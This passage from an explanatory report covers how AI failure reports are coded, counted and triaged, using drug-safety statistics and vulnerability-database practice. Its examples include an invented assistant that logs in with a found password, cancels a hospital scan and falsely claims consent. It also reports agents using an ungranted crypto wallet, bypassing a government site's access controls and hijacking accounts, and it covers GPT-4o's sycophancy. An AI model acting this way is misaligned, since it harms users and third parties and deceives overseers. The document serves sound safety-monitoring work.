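One safeguard is to keep the original text so that a wrong label can be corrected later. Drug regulators keep the reporter's words, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to paraphrase or "improve" a source when they copy it into the database. But keeping the text doesn't prompt anyone to check the label. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, describes reactions in its public database by their preferred terms, so people who search it will find "nausea" and not what the patient wrote.

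Another way to check whether the list of categories is out of date is to watch "other". If its share grows from 5% to 15% of reports, the list probably is out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But this check works only if coders are willing to use "other", and the category also fills up with vague reports. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a type of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the sources said too little. A form should therefore have separate boxes for "not enough information" and "clear, but fits nothing here". The second box will hold far fewer reports, so someone can read them all.

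Allowing several labels per report also helps. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident, so an editor doesn't have to choose. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one failure mode and one individual harm per incident. When a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, they coded the harm as loss of life and left the earlier psychological harm to be covered by the failure mode, "overreliance". With two harm labels they could have recorded both. The drawbacks of multiple labels are that coders forget some of them, as the Norwegian coders did, and that the totals add up to more than the number of reports.

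The last reply is to add a category when one is needed and recode the old reports. Jiao and colleagues added categories before settling their list, after coding a trial batch and finding that general harm types didn't properly fit cases of sexualisation, compulsive use or dependency on a chatbot. People skip the recoding because it is dull and expensive. The AI Incident Database's October 2026 guide has new vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants, but editors don't have to add it to older records.

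Tagging only some of the older reports is a reasonable way to save a small staff's time, but it can create a false trend. Suppose agents caused 100 incidents of one kind in each of two years, and editors tagged all of the second year's but only 20 of the first year's. A chart of the tag would show a fivefold increase even though the number of incidents hadn't changed. Language models make recoding much easier, but the same model needs to recode both years. If a company used an older model for the first year, some of the difference could come from the change of model.

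Together, the replies provide a workable system for handling failures that someone has already noticed. They help less with the first report of a new kind of failure, which has to reach a coder who is willing to say that no category on the list fits.

### One report under three schemes

Suppose an AI company receives this complaint:

> I asked the assistant to fix the clashes in our family calendar. It had no access to my wife's account, so it found her password in my notes, logged in and cancelled her hospital scan. Then it told me she had agreed to it.

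| Scheme | Likely code | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, by harm | Tangible harm if the delay affected her health or cost money, otherwise intangible harm to privacy | How the assistant got into the account |
| GMF, by technical cause | Purpose: scheduling. Technology: language model. Cause: a guess, marked "potential" | The wife and her scan |
| OWASP, by weakness | Excessive agency | That the assistant got around a limit, and whom this hurt |

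Under the harm scheme, the code depends on luck. If the wife had noticed the cancellation and got her appointment back the same day, a coder might have recorded a near miss, even though the assistant's behaviour would have been the same.

The technical scheme requires a cause, which the husband can't know. It might be the model's training, the instructions the model received or a badly designed connection to his notes. Marking the cause as "potential" is honest, but an engineer who searches for known causes won't find the report.

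"Excessive agency" seems to be the best category for this complaint, and it would send it to the right team. But the label mostly suggests an agent whose owner gave it too much access, while this agent had been given no access to the account and used a password it found. If the company responded by granting agents fewer permissions, that might not prevent the same thing from happening again.

None of the three codes records that the assistant lied about the wife's consent. A coder allowed to add a second OWASP label might choose "misinformation", which would group the complaint with deepfakes and political propaganda.

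A separate observation field, like the one in the record of the Pennsylvania user's complaint about ChatGPT, would preserve details that the codes leave out: "Used a password nobody had given it, then claimed consent it did not have." A search of that field might find the report of the agent that lost access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. The harms, a cancelled scan and some unwanted chat messages, have little in common, but in both cases an agent without access used someone else's account.

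## How a new failure is told from a known one

A company that receives the complaint about the cancelled hospital scan may already have 300 reports of its assistant changing calendars without permission. A reviewer who looks only at the calendar change would count this as the 301st, and could miss that it may be the first report of an agent logging in with a password it found. So a reviewer has to decide which part of a complaint to compare with earlier ones.

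### Four ways a failure can be new

In pharmacovigilance, a signal may concern a reaction that nobody had linked to the drug, or a change in a reaction that doctors already knew about. AI failures can also be new in more than one way:

| What is new | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An agent logs in with a password it found in a user's notes | One report, if the reader knows that nothing like it is on file |
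| Cause | A chatbot gives wrong doses, as it did before, but now because it confuses two drugs | A detail that the older reports lack |
| Setting | A model known for inventing court rulings starts inventing entries in medical records | The product, language or type of user in each report |
| Frequency | An agent deletes files twice as often after an update | A count of reports, and a measure of how much people use the agent |

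Changes in a failure's setting or frequency usually become visible only when someone compares many reports. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, once gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. Complaints about YouTube's recommendations were not new, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the study also found that people who didn't speak English fared worst, which no single volunteer could have known.

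### Counting what is out of proportion

Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to look for unusual patterns in reports. They seldom know how many people took a drug without any trouble, so they compare its reports with those about other drugs. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

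Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about AI systems, 400 of them about one assistant:

| | Deleted files without permission | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Other systems | 60 | 9,540 | 9,600 |

PRR = (20 / 400) / (60 / 9,600) = 5% / 0.625% = 8

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports of a problem with the number expected if the problem were equally common everywhere. Deletions make up 80 of the 10,000 reports, or 0.8%, so 400 reports should include about 3.2 deletions.

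IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(20.5 / 3.7) ≈ 2.5

An information component (IC) of 0 means that as many reports arrived as expected, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. Adding 0.5 to both counts keeps very small expected counts from producing huge ratios. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports and one arrives, the plain ratio is 100, but with the 0.5 added it is only about 3.

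To check how far chance could explain the result, analysts also calculate a 95% interval for the IC and look at its lower end, called IC025. A value above 0 usually counts as disproportionate, and for the 20 deletions it is about 1.8. UMC, which maintains VigiBase, uses IC025 as one of five inputs when it ranks possible signals.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 reports merely repeat one viral case that another of the 20 already describes. Removing them changes the picture:

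| | All reports | Without the 15 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions reported | 20 of 400 | 5 of 385 |
| PRR | 8 | 2.1 |
| Expected deletions | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| IC | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| IC025 | 1.8 | −0.7 |

The five remaining reports are still twice as many as expected, but chance alone would produce five or more about 11% of the time. An analyst who checks 200 combinations of product and problem would see many such results. But if the 15 reports came from 15 people who had each lost files, deleting them as duplicates would hide a real eightfold excess.

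### Publicity, masking and missing exposure

Even without duplicates, a high ratio may have little to do with how the assistant behaves. Suppose all 20 reports come from different people, but 16 arrived in the week after a newspaper covered the problem. The losses are real, but most of these people might never have reported them without the article. An analyst can partly check for this by sorting the reports by when the deletion happened instead of when the complaint was made. If the deletions are spread over the previous year, the assistant probably didn't get worse that week.

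The people who run a database can also affect what others report to it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AI Incident Database, whose blog said that deepfake fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such coverage can lead more people to report deepfake fraud, and the extra reports then seem to confirm the headline.

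Large known problems can also mask small ones. Suppose an update makes the same assistant rude, and 1,600 people complain about its tone. The 20 deletions now make up 1% of its 2,000 reports instead of 5%, and the PRR falls from 8 to 1.6, although just as many people lost files. Reports about a competitor can have the same effect. If a rival agent had 500 reports of deleted files, deletions would make up 5.5% of the reports about other systems, and the original assistant's PRR would fall to 0.9. In both cases, analysts can leave out the reports about the known problem and recalculate the ratio, but only if they know which problem is responsible.

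A PRR also depends on which reports are used for comparison. If most of the other 9,600 reports concern chatbots with no access to files, a PRR of 8 may show only that this assistant can delete files and the others can't. Comparing this assistant with other agents would be more useful.

Neither measure is a rate of failure, because neither accounts for how much the agent is used. An agent with 20 reported deletions in a million sessions has a rate of 20 per million, while one with only 5 in 100,000 sessions has a higher rate, 50 per million. The company that runs an agent knows how many sessions there were, but outsiders usually have to guess.

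### Two attempts to correct the counts

Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, try to separate a rise in failures from a rise in use or attention. Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where agencies have to act on case counts that arrive late and depend on who gets tested. They applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, which 1,114 reports described between March 2017 and September 2025:

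1. Estimate how long incidents take to reach the database, and raise the figures for recent months to allow for those still to come.
2. Allow for how widely people use the technology. Nobody counts deepfakes, so the researchers used the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that eight deepfake programs had on GitHub, giving older stars less weight.
3. Allow for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake".
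4. Look for dates when the remaining level of incidents changes abruptly.

The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures jumped in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared when the researchers varied their settings. But stars are a weak measure of use, because they show that programmers were interested in a tool, not that anybody made a deepfake with it, and commercial apps have none. The paper links the jump to the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, after the jump.

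The paper's full set of rules would class deepfakes since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated" (common but under some control). Abraham and colleagues preferred "endemic unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

The researchers could test the approach more directly on self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California have to report every collision to the state within ten days. The 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database were a poor guide to those reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also assigned each month to a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from each source. The two sets of phases agreed barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06.

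This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to follow AI failures through the news, since self-driving cars get more press coverage than most AI products. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics can inform a panel of experts but can't replace it. McGregor, a co-author of both papers, described estimating current risks from incomplete reports as "possible! But also super hard".

The other paper, by Mengesha and colleagues, estimates harm and exposure separately before comparing them. The analyst first writes a question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as harm, and over what period. The earlier estimates for chatbots and self-harm came from this method. The trends in exposure and in harm per use then determine a category:

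| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The chatbots and self-harm case is labelled "mitigating" because use grew faster than the number of bad conversations. That label is less certain than it appears in the table. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by about 1.5. The result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "escalating" 9.8% of the time, and unclassifiable otherwise.

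They also declined to classify deepfake scams, because fraudsters don't publish their activity and failed attempts go unreported. That seems wiser than relying on GitHub stars. They acknowledge another limit, that the method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Someone has to notice and describe a new kind of failure before anyone can estimate its trend.

### Testing as reports arrive

An analyst who recalculates a ratio every morning will eventually see it cross the threshold by chance. A sequential test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the analyst checks.

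Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use such tests to find groups that a system harms more than others. The tests compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose people over 65 are 10% of an assistant's users, and the analyst wants to know whether they file more than 20% of the reports, twice their share of users.

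The analyst starts with an imaginary $1. Each report from someone over 65 multiplies the money by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the bets break even on average:

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

If the group's share of reports is 20% or less, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is good evidence that the share is above 20%. If the group actually files 40% of the reports, the money typically grows by about 11% per report and passes $20 after about 30 reports. The researchers' version adjusts the size of the bets as it goes. It also sets a higher target when testing many groups, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

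A group may file many reports only because it is quicker to complain. To draw conclusions about harm, the analyst must know each group's share of users and assume a limit on how much more likely than average a group is to report a harm. Suppose a group files 1.75 times its share of reports and is at most 25% more likely than average to report a given harm. Its risk is then at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 / 1.25). But if the group is twice as likely as average to report, the same figures are no evidence of extra risk. The basic test also assumes that reports are independent, which they aren't when a post goes viral. The researchers say other versions can relax this assumption.

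Researchers tried the betting test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Taking the reports in the order they arrived, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, by 8 May. Studies later confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

Mortgage refusals were a harder case, which the researchers tested by simulating complaints from people turned down in real loan decisions. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 638 reports to find a group with 1.2 times its expected share of reports. A threshold of 1.8 raised this average to over 16,000. The groups it found faced a higher risk, typically 1.7 to 2 times the average. When the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the test raised alarms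 sooner but picked out groups that were less badly affected.

The myocarditis result benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which reaction to test. They suggest that doctors' early case studies would have alerted a regulator to that reaction. An AI company could use the same method to learn whether a known failure has reached a new setting, for example whether people who use an agent in Spanish report deleted files disproportionately often.

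Dai has since worked with another team on a method that doesn't need the problem to be named in advance. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. A neural network learns features that recur in the posts, and a language model describes each one, for example as "emotional support or therapy". As new posts arrive, one sequential test checks whether a feature is becoming more common, and another checks whether the existing features still describe the posts well. If they don't, the network learns a new set, and an analyst can see what has appeared. This is probably the closest thing to an automatic alarm for new behaviour, although it needs enough posts about the behaviour to change the overall mix.

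Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers calculate that their tests would have detected the trend by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. Nobody ran the tests at the time, and five months is still a long delay. More posts about a subject also don't necessarily mean that the AI is failing. Among the therapy posts, about 20% described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert in October would have been a good reason to read the posts and find out whether anyone was being harmed.

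### When there are only one or two reports

Statistics are little help with a single report. If nobody has ever reported a similar failure in any product, the expected count is practically zero. One report then gives an IC025 of about −2.2, two give about −0.3, and only the third brings it above 0. Requiring a value above 0 keeps analysts from chasing coincidences, but somebody has to find the first two reports another way.

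An expert can recognise an odd case without a comparison group. Doctors published case studies of myocarditis in small numbers of vaccinated patients before anyone had analysed the databases, because they knew the condition is unusual in healthy teenagers. A reviewer of AI complaints needs similar background knowledge, including what each product can do and which failures the company has already seen.

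Sidhu and colleagues describe fault-tree analysis, a way to make this kind of reading more systematic. The investigator starts with the bad outcome and works backwards through the conditions that made it possible. For the cancelled scan, the assistant had to find the password, have a way to log in with it, decide to do so, and cancel the appointment without asking the wife. The reviewer can compare each step with earlier reports. If the company has often seen cancellations without confirmation, the new failure is the unauthorised login. Researchers have used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, which could save time on the first draft, but the model may suggest a plausible cause for which the report contains no evidence.

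Text similarity can help the expert decide what to read. Matching models like the one Russo and colleagues tested find the known incident closest to each report. A company could instead use the scores to pick out reports with no close match. Many of these would be useless, because vague reports such as "it's broken again" don't closely match any incident either. Two unmatched reports that resemble each other are more interesting, especially if they come from unconnected people. The method would still miss the link between the cancelled scan and the Discord account, because the two reports share few words.

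A company can also check a single report against its usage logs by describing the behaviour to a language model and having it search past sessions. Suppose it searches 100,000 sessions and finds 12 in which an agent used a password nobody had given it. Staff then know that the failure recurs and roughly how often, and they can look up which versions are affected. If the search finds none, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, provided that the model would have recognised the behaviour. At 10 million sessions a month, there could still be up to 300 cases a month.

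Companies also search their logs without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for in conversations with Claude. Dai, Raji and colleagues explain that Clio uses k-means clustering, which chooses a fixed number of central points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. Claude then labels the groups. This works well for finding common uses but much less well for finding rare failures, because k-means assigns every conversation to a group, and three strange conversations in a million would end up in a large group about calendars or coding.

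Newer systems look for signs of trouble instead of particular topics. OpenAI, for example, searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, but this can work only if the user notices that something is wrong. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by October 2026 the company had also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all model activity during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing.

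### What the public finds that a company misses

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

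OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Meanwhile, users had posted many examples on social media, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

Dai, Raji and colleagues call this public feedback essential, and suggest that likes and reposts on X helped by showing how many people had the same problem. OpenAI is less specific, mentioning two days of watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". The complaints evidently contributed, but OpenAI might have withdrawn the model without them, perhaps a few days later.

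User feedback also contributed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this favoured more agreeable replies. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one answer, and most people like being told they are right. The people who complained had noticed a pattern, or had seen what the model was telling others. A company that only adds up its ratings would miss what these people noticed.

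The sycophancy that followed the April update to GPT‑4o was unusually easy for the public to notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The change seemed to affect everyone at once, and the examples were often funny enough to share. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National magazines and newspapers covered them, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively. This was partly because restoring an older model would not have solved the problem, and perhaps also because each story looked like one person's misfortune. Failures that develop slowly and in private rarely go viral, so an analyst has to bring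 the reports together.

Usage figures can also make a problem look smaller than it is. OpenAI has reported that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT are about companionship or emotional matters. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and posts on the Reddit forum rose from an average of 125 a day to about 700. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that at least 30% of the main complaints about GPT-5 that week involved emotional support or attachment. People write when they feel strongly, so the complaints don't measure how common such use is, but they do show how much it mattered to those affected.

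The public could not have found most of the agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Forlini counted 19 of them by 16 October, on a page that OpenAI set up after the July hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Most happened in May or June. The four newest reports all concerned events in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

In one case, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment. In another, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader assessed its work at the time but did not consistently flag the behaviour. No customer was using these models, and a website owner might have seen only unusual traffic.

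OpenAI seems to have found many of the incidents by reviewing old agent activity. In late September, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the review would take months. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In these cases the organisations learned from OpenAI what its agents had done, rather than reporting it to the company.

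In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). This is good evidence that journalists can reveal what a company has left out, but weaker evidence that internal monitoring missed the incident, since OpenAI may have known about it and said nothing.

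The public has the greatest advantage when the harm happens outside the company's systems. A log may contain the chatbot's advice about a blood thinner, but not the two doses that the father missed. It may contain the Excel macro that OpenAI's researchers examined, but not the empty spreadsheet, until the user comes back to complain. Sometimes the injured person isn't a user. The wife whose scan the assistant cancelled never talked to it, so she had no feedback button to press. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that a reporting system could also accept reports from users' friends and relatives, and from other people the AI affects.

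## Which reports to examine first, and how to check what was discarded

Suppose an AI company has five reviewers who each read 40 reports a day, or 200 in total. If 260 reports arrive each day, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,800 after 30 days. A team that reads reports in order of arrival would then take nine days to reach a new one. After six months it would take 54 days, which is far too long if the report concerns an agent that is deleting people's files.

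Two more reviewers would raise capacity to 280 reports a day, but the team would still need 90 days to clear the backlog, and an 8% rise in reports would stop its progress. The original five could also keep pace by reading 52 reports each a day. That would leave about nine minutes per report instead of twelve, and a hurried reader is more likely to miss an odd detail such as a borrowed password. The number of reports can grow much faster than the staff, so the company eventually needs a rule about which ones nobody will read closely.

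### Four rankings of the same reports

People often use "priority" for a mixture of four things. Severity is how bad the harm was or could be. Urgency is how much worse things will get if nobody acts soon. Credibility is how likely it is that the events happened as described, and novelty is whether the failure is missing from the recipient's files. Here are four invented reports, with 1 as the top rank:

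| Report | Severity | Urgency | Credibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man died last year after a chatbot gave him the wrong dose of a painkiller. His family encloses printed chats. The company has withdrawn that model and knows of similar cases. | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Since this morning, a shop's support bot has been showing customers each other's addresses. One of them sends a cropped screenshot. | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
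| A chatbot invented a court ruling. The user attaches the full conversation and its identifier. | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| An assistant opened a second account in a user's name to get around a spending limit. The user has no transcript. | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Sorting by severity puts the death first, although examining it a day sooner would probably not prevent further harm. Sorting by credibility puts the court ruling first, although the company would learn nothing from it. The report about the second account would then come last, even though it is the most likely to describe something the company has never seen.

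Adding up the ranks puts the leaked addresses first, which seems right, but a combined score can easily hide a report that is excellent in one respect and poor in another. In the scoring guide in the study of scheming posts on X, for example, a 5 could mean a serious act with partial evidence or a minor one with better evidence, and readers couldn't tell which from the score.

Separate queues avoid some of this. The company could handle urgent reports the day they arrive and reserve 20 of its 200 daily places for reports that look new, even if the evidence is weak. Credibility is the easiest of the four to change, because the company can ask the user for a date and look for the session in its logs. A few minutes of checking might move the report about the second account from last place to first.

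### Lists, evidence scores and severity scales

The simplest ordering rule is a list of events that someone always examines. The European Medicines Agency has a list of 62 "designated medical events", conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, gives anaphylactic shock, blindness and liver failure as examples. The agency's *Signal management* calls the list a "safety net" that applies regardless of the statistics. Two reports of blindness after a new drug can therefore get attention even though two are too few to pass the usual IC025 test.

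An AI company's list might include an agent using a password nobody gave it, a chatbot encouraging suicide, and a model hiding an action from its user. The list has to stay short to be useful. European regulators also have a list of more than 7,500 "important" medical events, which is far too long to serve as a safety net. A short list also leaves out any failure its writers haven't thought of.

Drug safety regulators do the rest of the sorting with statistics and expert reading. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, so this review started from about a thousand patterns rather than from individual reports. The EU's expert committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, but national regulators supplied 27 of them, so the 60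 are not simply a subset of the 1,201.

UMC's vigiRank orders such patterns by the strength of the evidence. It scores pairs of one drug and one reaction, using all the reports that link them. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, describe its five ingredients:

- whether reports of the pair are disproportionately common
- how many reports score at least 0.9 out of 1 for completeness
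- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of what happened
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected

The model multiplies each ingredient by a weight learned from data and adds up the results. In the paper's fictional example, a pair has eight reports, of which three are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account. Reporting is disproportionate, and four countries have an excess. The total comes to −1.45, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1:

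1 / (1 + e^1.45) ≈ 0.19

The highest possible score is 0.34. A pair with disproportionate reporting and nothing else scores 0.023, so it would rank far below the eight reports in the example.

UMC tried this on real data in May 2014. Staff assessed the top 194 pairs in the ranking, and six became signals, or one in 32. Between 2009 and 2013, when staff reviewed pairs whose IC025 had risen above 0 for the first time, 19 of 1,592 became signals, or one in 84. That is a large saving of expert time, but six signals are not many. Different people also did the first assessments in the two periods, and the top of a ranking should contain a higher proportion of signals than everything above a threshold. The comparison doesn't show how many signals were further down the vigiRank list.

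Severity is not among the five ingredients. UMC first limited the list to new drugs and a set of critical reactions, then ranked what was left by evidence. An AI company could follow the same order, but it would need to make two changes. It would have to admit single reports, because the trial only ranked pairs reported from at least two countries, which would have excluded a single report of a new failure. It would also have to give completeness less weight, because a language model can now fill in every field, making completeness a weaker sign of a careful reporter than it was in 2014.

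Software teams usually begin with severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether it exposes data. A coarse scale can save a lot of work. At curl, for example, over 90% of submissions ranked below high severity.

Finer scores are less dependable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a test in which pairs of the office's own security specialists answered the CVSS questions for 69 vulnerabilities. The two specialists in a pair gave identical answers for only eight (12%). A single different answer counted as a mismatch, and the specialists did not do this work every day. Still, a company that plans to order its complaints by a severity score should first check whether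 two reviewers would rank the same complaint the same way.

### The database that stopped analysing everything

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, ran into the capacity problem with its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database copies each new CVE entry within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the affected products and other details, a step NIST calls enrichment. Security software uses these details to work out which of a customer's machines need a fix.

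The analysts kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed. That May, NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, and NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST (2026), announcing a new policy, reports that analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before.

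On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to analyse everything. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the three classes that now come first:

| Class | What puts an entry in it |
|---|---|
| Known exploited vulnerabilities | Attackers have already used the flaw, according to a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Government software | The flaw affects software that the federal government uses |
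| Critical software | The flaw affects a type of program named under a 2021 executive order, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools |

Other new entries stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved the backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026 into the category "Not Scheduled", and will consider them only as resources allow. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich an entry.

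A clerk could apply most of these criteria without understanding the flaw, so they are quick enough to use on tens of thousands of entries. The labels are also public, so users can see that nobody has analysed an entry and look for an analysis elsewhere. Users get no such warning when a company leaves complaints in a queue it will never finish.

The main objection is that important flaws will fall outside the three classes, and NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Help Net Security adds that nobody knows how quickly NIST will act on emailed requests. The first class also covers only flaws that attackers have already exploited. In The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026), Trey Ford of Bugcrowd argues that no central office can do triage at this volume, and that researchers testing live systems are a better guide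 to what needs fixing. Bugcrowd sells access to such researchers, but his point about volume is hard to dispute.

The inspector general's findings suggest that NIST could have coped better. At least 21,000 times, NIST and CISA had both carried out the same enrichment task on an entry. NIST had also told analysts to put known exploited vulnerabilities first but set no deadline, and 34% of the 226 entries checked missed the inspector general's standard of one weekday. NIST now aims to enrich these vulnerabilities within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026).

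Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted a Cisco engineer's prediction of 70,135 CVEs for the year, but the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). To cover them all, the analysts would have had to process well over twice as many as in 2025, their record year. In August, NIST asked the public how it should automate more of the work, with answers due by 13 October, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

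An AI company could use similar classes, such as reports about failures that have already injured someone, products for children or hospitals, and agents with access to money or passwords. Reports of a new failure that first appeared in a minor product and hurt nobody would then probably go unread, so the company also needs some way to check the unread reports.

### How a regulator missed the ignition switch

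NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, takes complaints from drivers and crash reports from companies. Its worst documented triage failure involved a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts*, a 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, says the fault could shut down the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM has recalled 8.7 million vehicles because of it since February 2014. The audit's summary mentions more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries linked to the switches.

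Drivers had complained about airbags failing to open in some GM models as early as 2003. *NHTSA Failed Consumers Over Automotive Safety* (The Truth About Cars, 2015) reports an audit's finding that NHTSA set aside about 90% of the complaints it received each day, after screeners had spent seconds on each. One screener went through over 78,000 in a year, or about 330 a day, alongside other duties. Even eight hours a day of screening alone would have allowed less than a minute and a half per complaint.

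The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, summarised what the audit found about the recalled models. The first screener passed on 27 complaints, or 3%. More senior screeners noticed that 11 of these involved airbags that had not opened, but took them no further because they saw "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard". Staff prepared three proposals for an investigation, but none went ahead. NHTSA also had 13 field reports about airbags from GM, but didn't analyse 12 of them until after the recall because GM had sent them in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't read.

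The best clue was a state trooper's report on a 2006 crash in Wisconsin that killed two young women. The report blamed the ignition switch, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The DOT Office of Inspector General found that two NHTSA reviewers looked at the report and neither noted the link. Investigators misunderstood how newer airbags worked, so they did not see why a switch would matter. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* quotes NHTSA's admission that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's explanations.

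NHTSA defended itself to the Senate Commerce Committee by saying it had examined complaints, crash investigations and other data several times without finding enough evidence of a defect trend. GM had also hidden some of the information NHTSA needed. Both points are fair, but requiring a trend was part of the problem, because the trooper had proposed a cause that engineers could probably have tested on one car without waiting for more crashes.

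The audit found that NHTSA's defects office favoured problems likely to lead to a recall, as the DOT Office of Inspector General later told the Senate. That preference is understandable in a small office that has to show results, but it favours faults that are already easy to prove over unfamiliar ones, which start with little proof. More screeners might have forwarded more of the complaints, but they would not have corrected the misunderstanding about airbags.

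### Auditing the discarded pile

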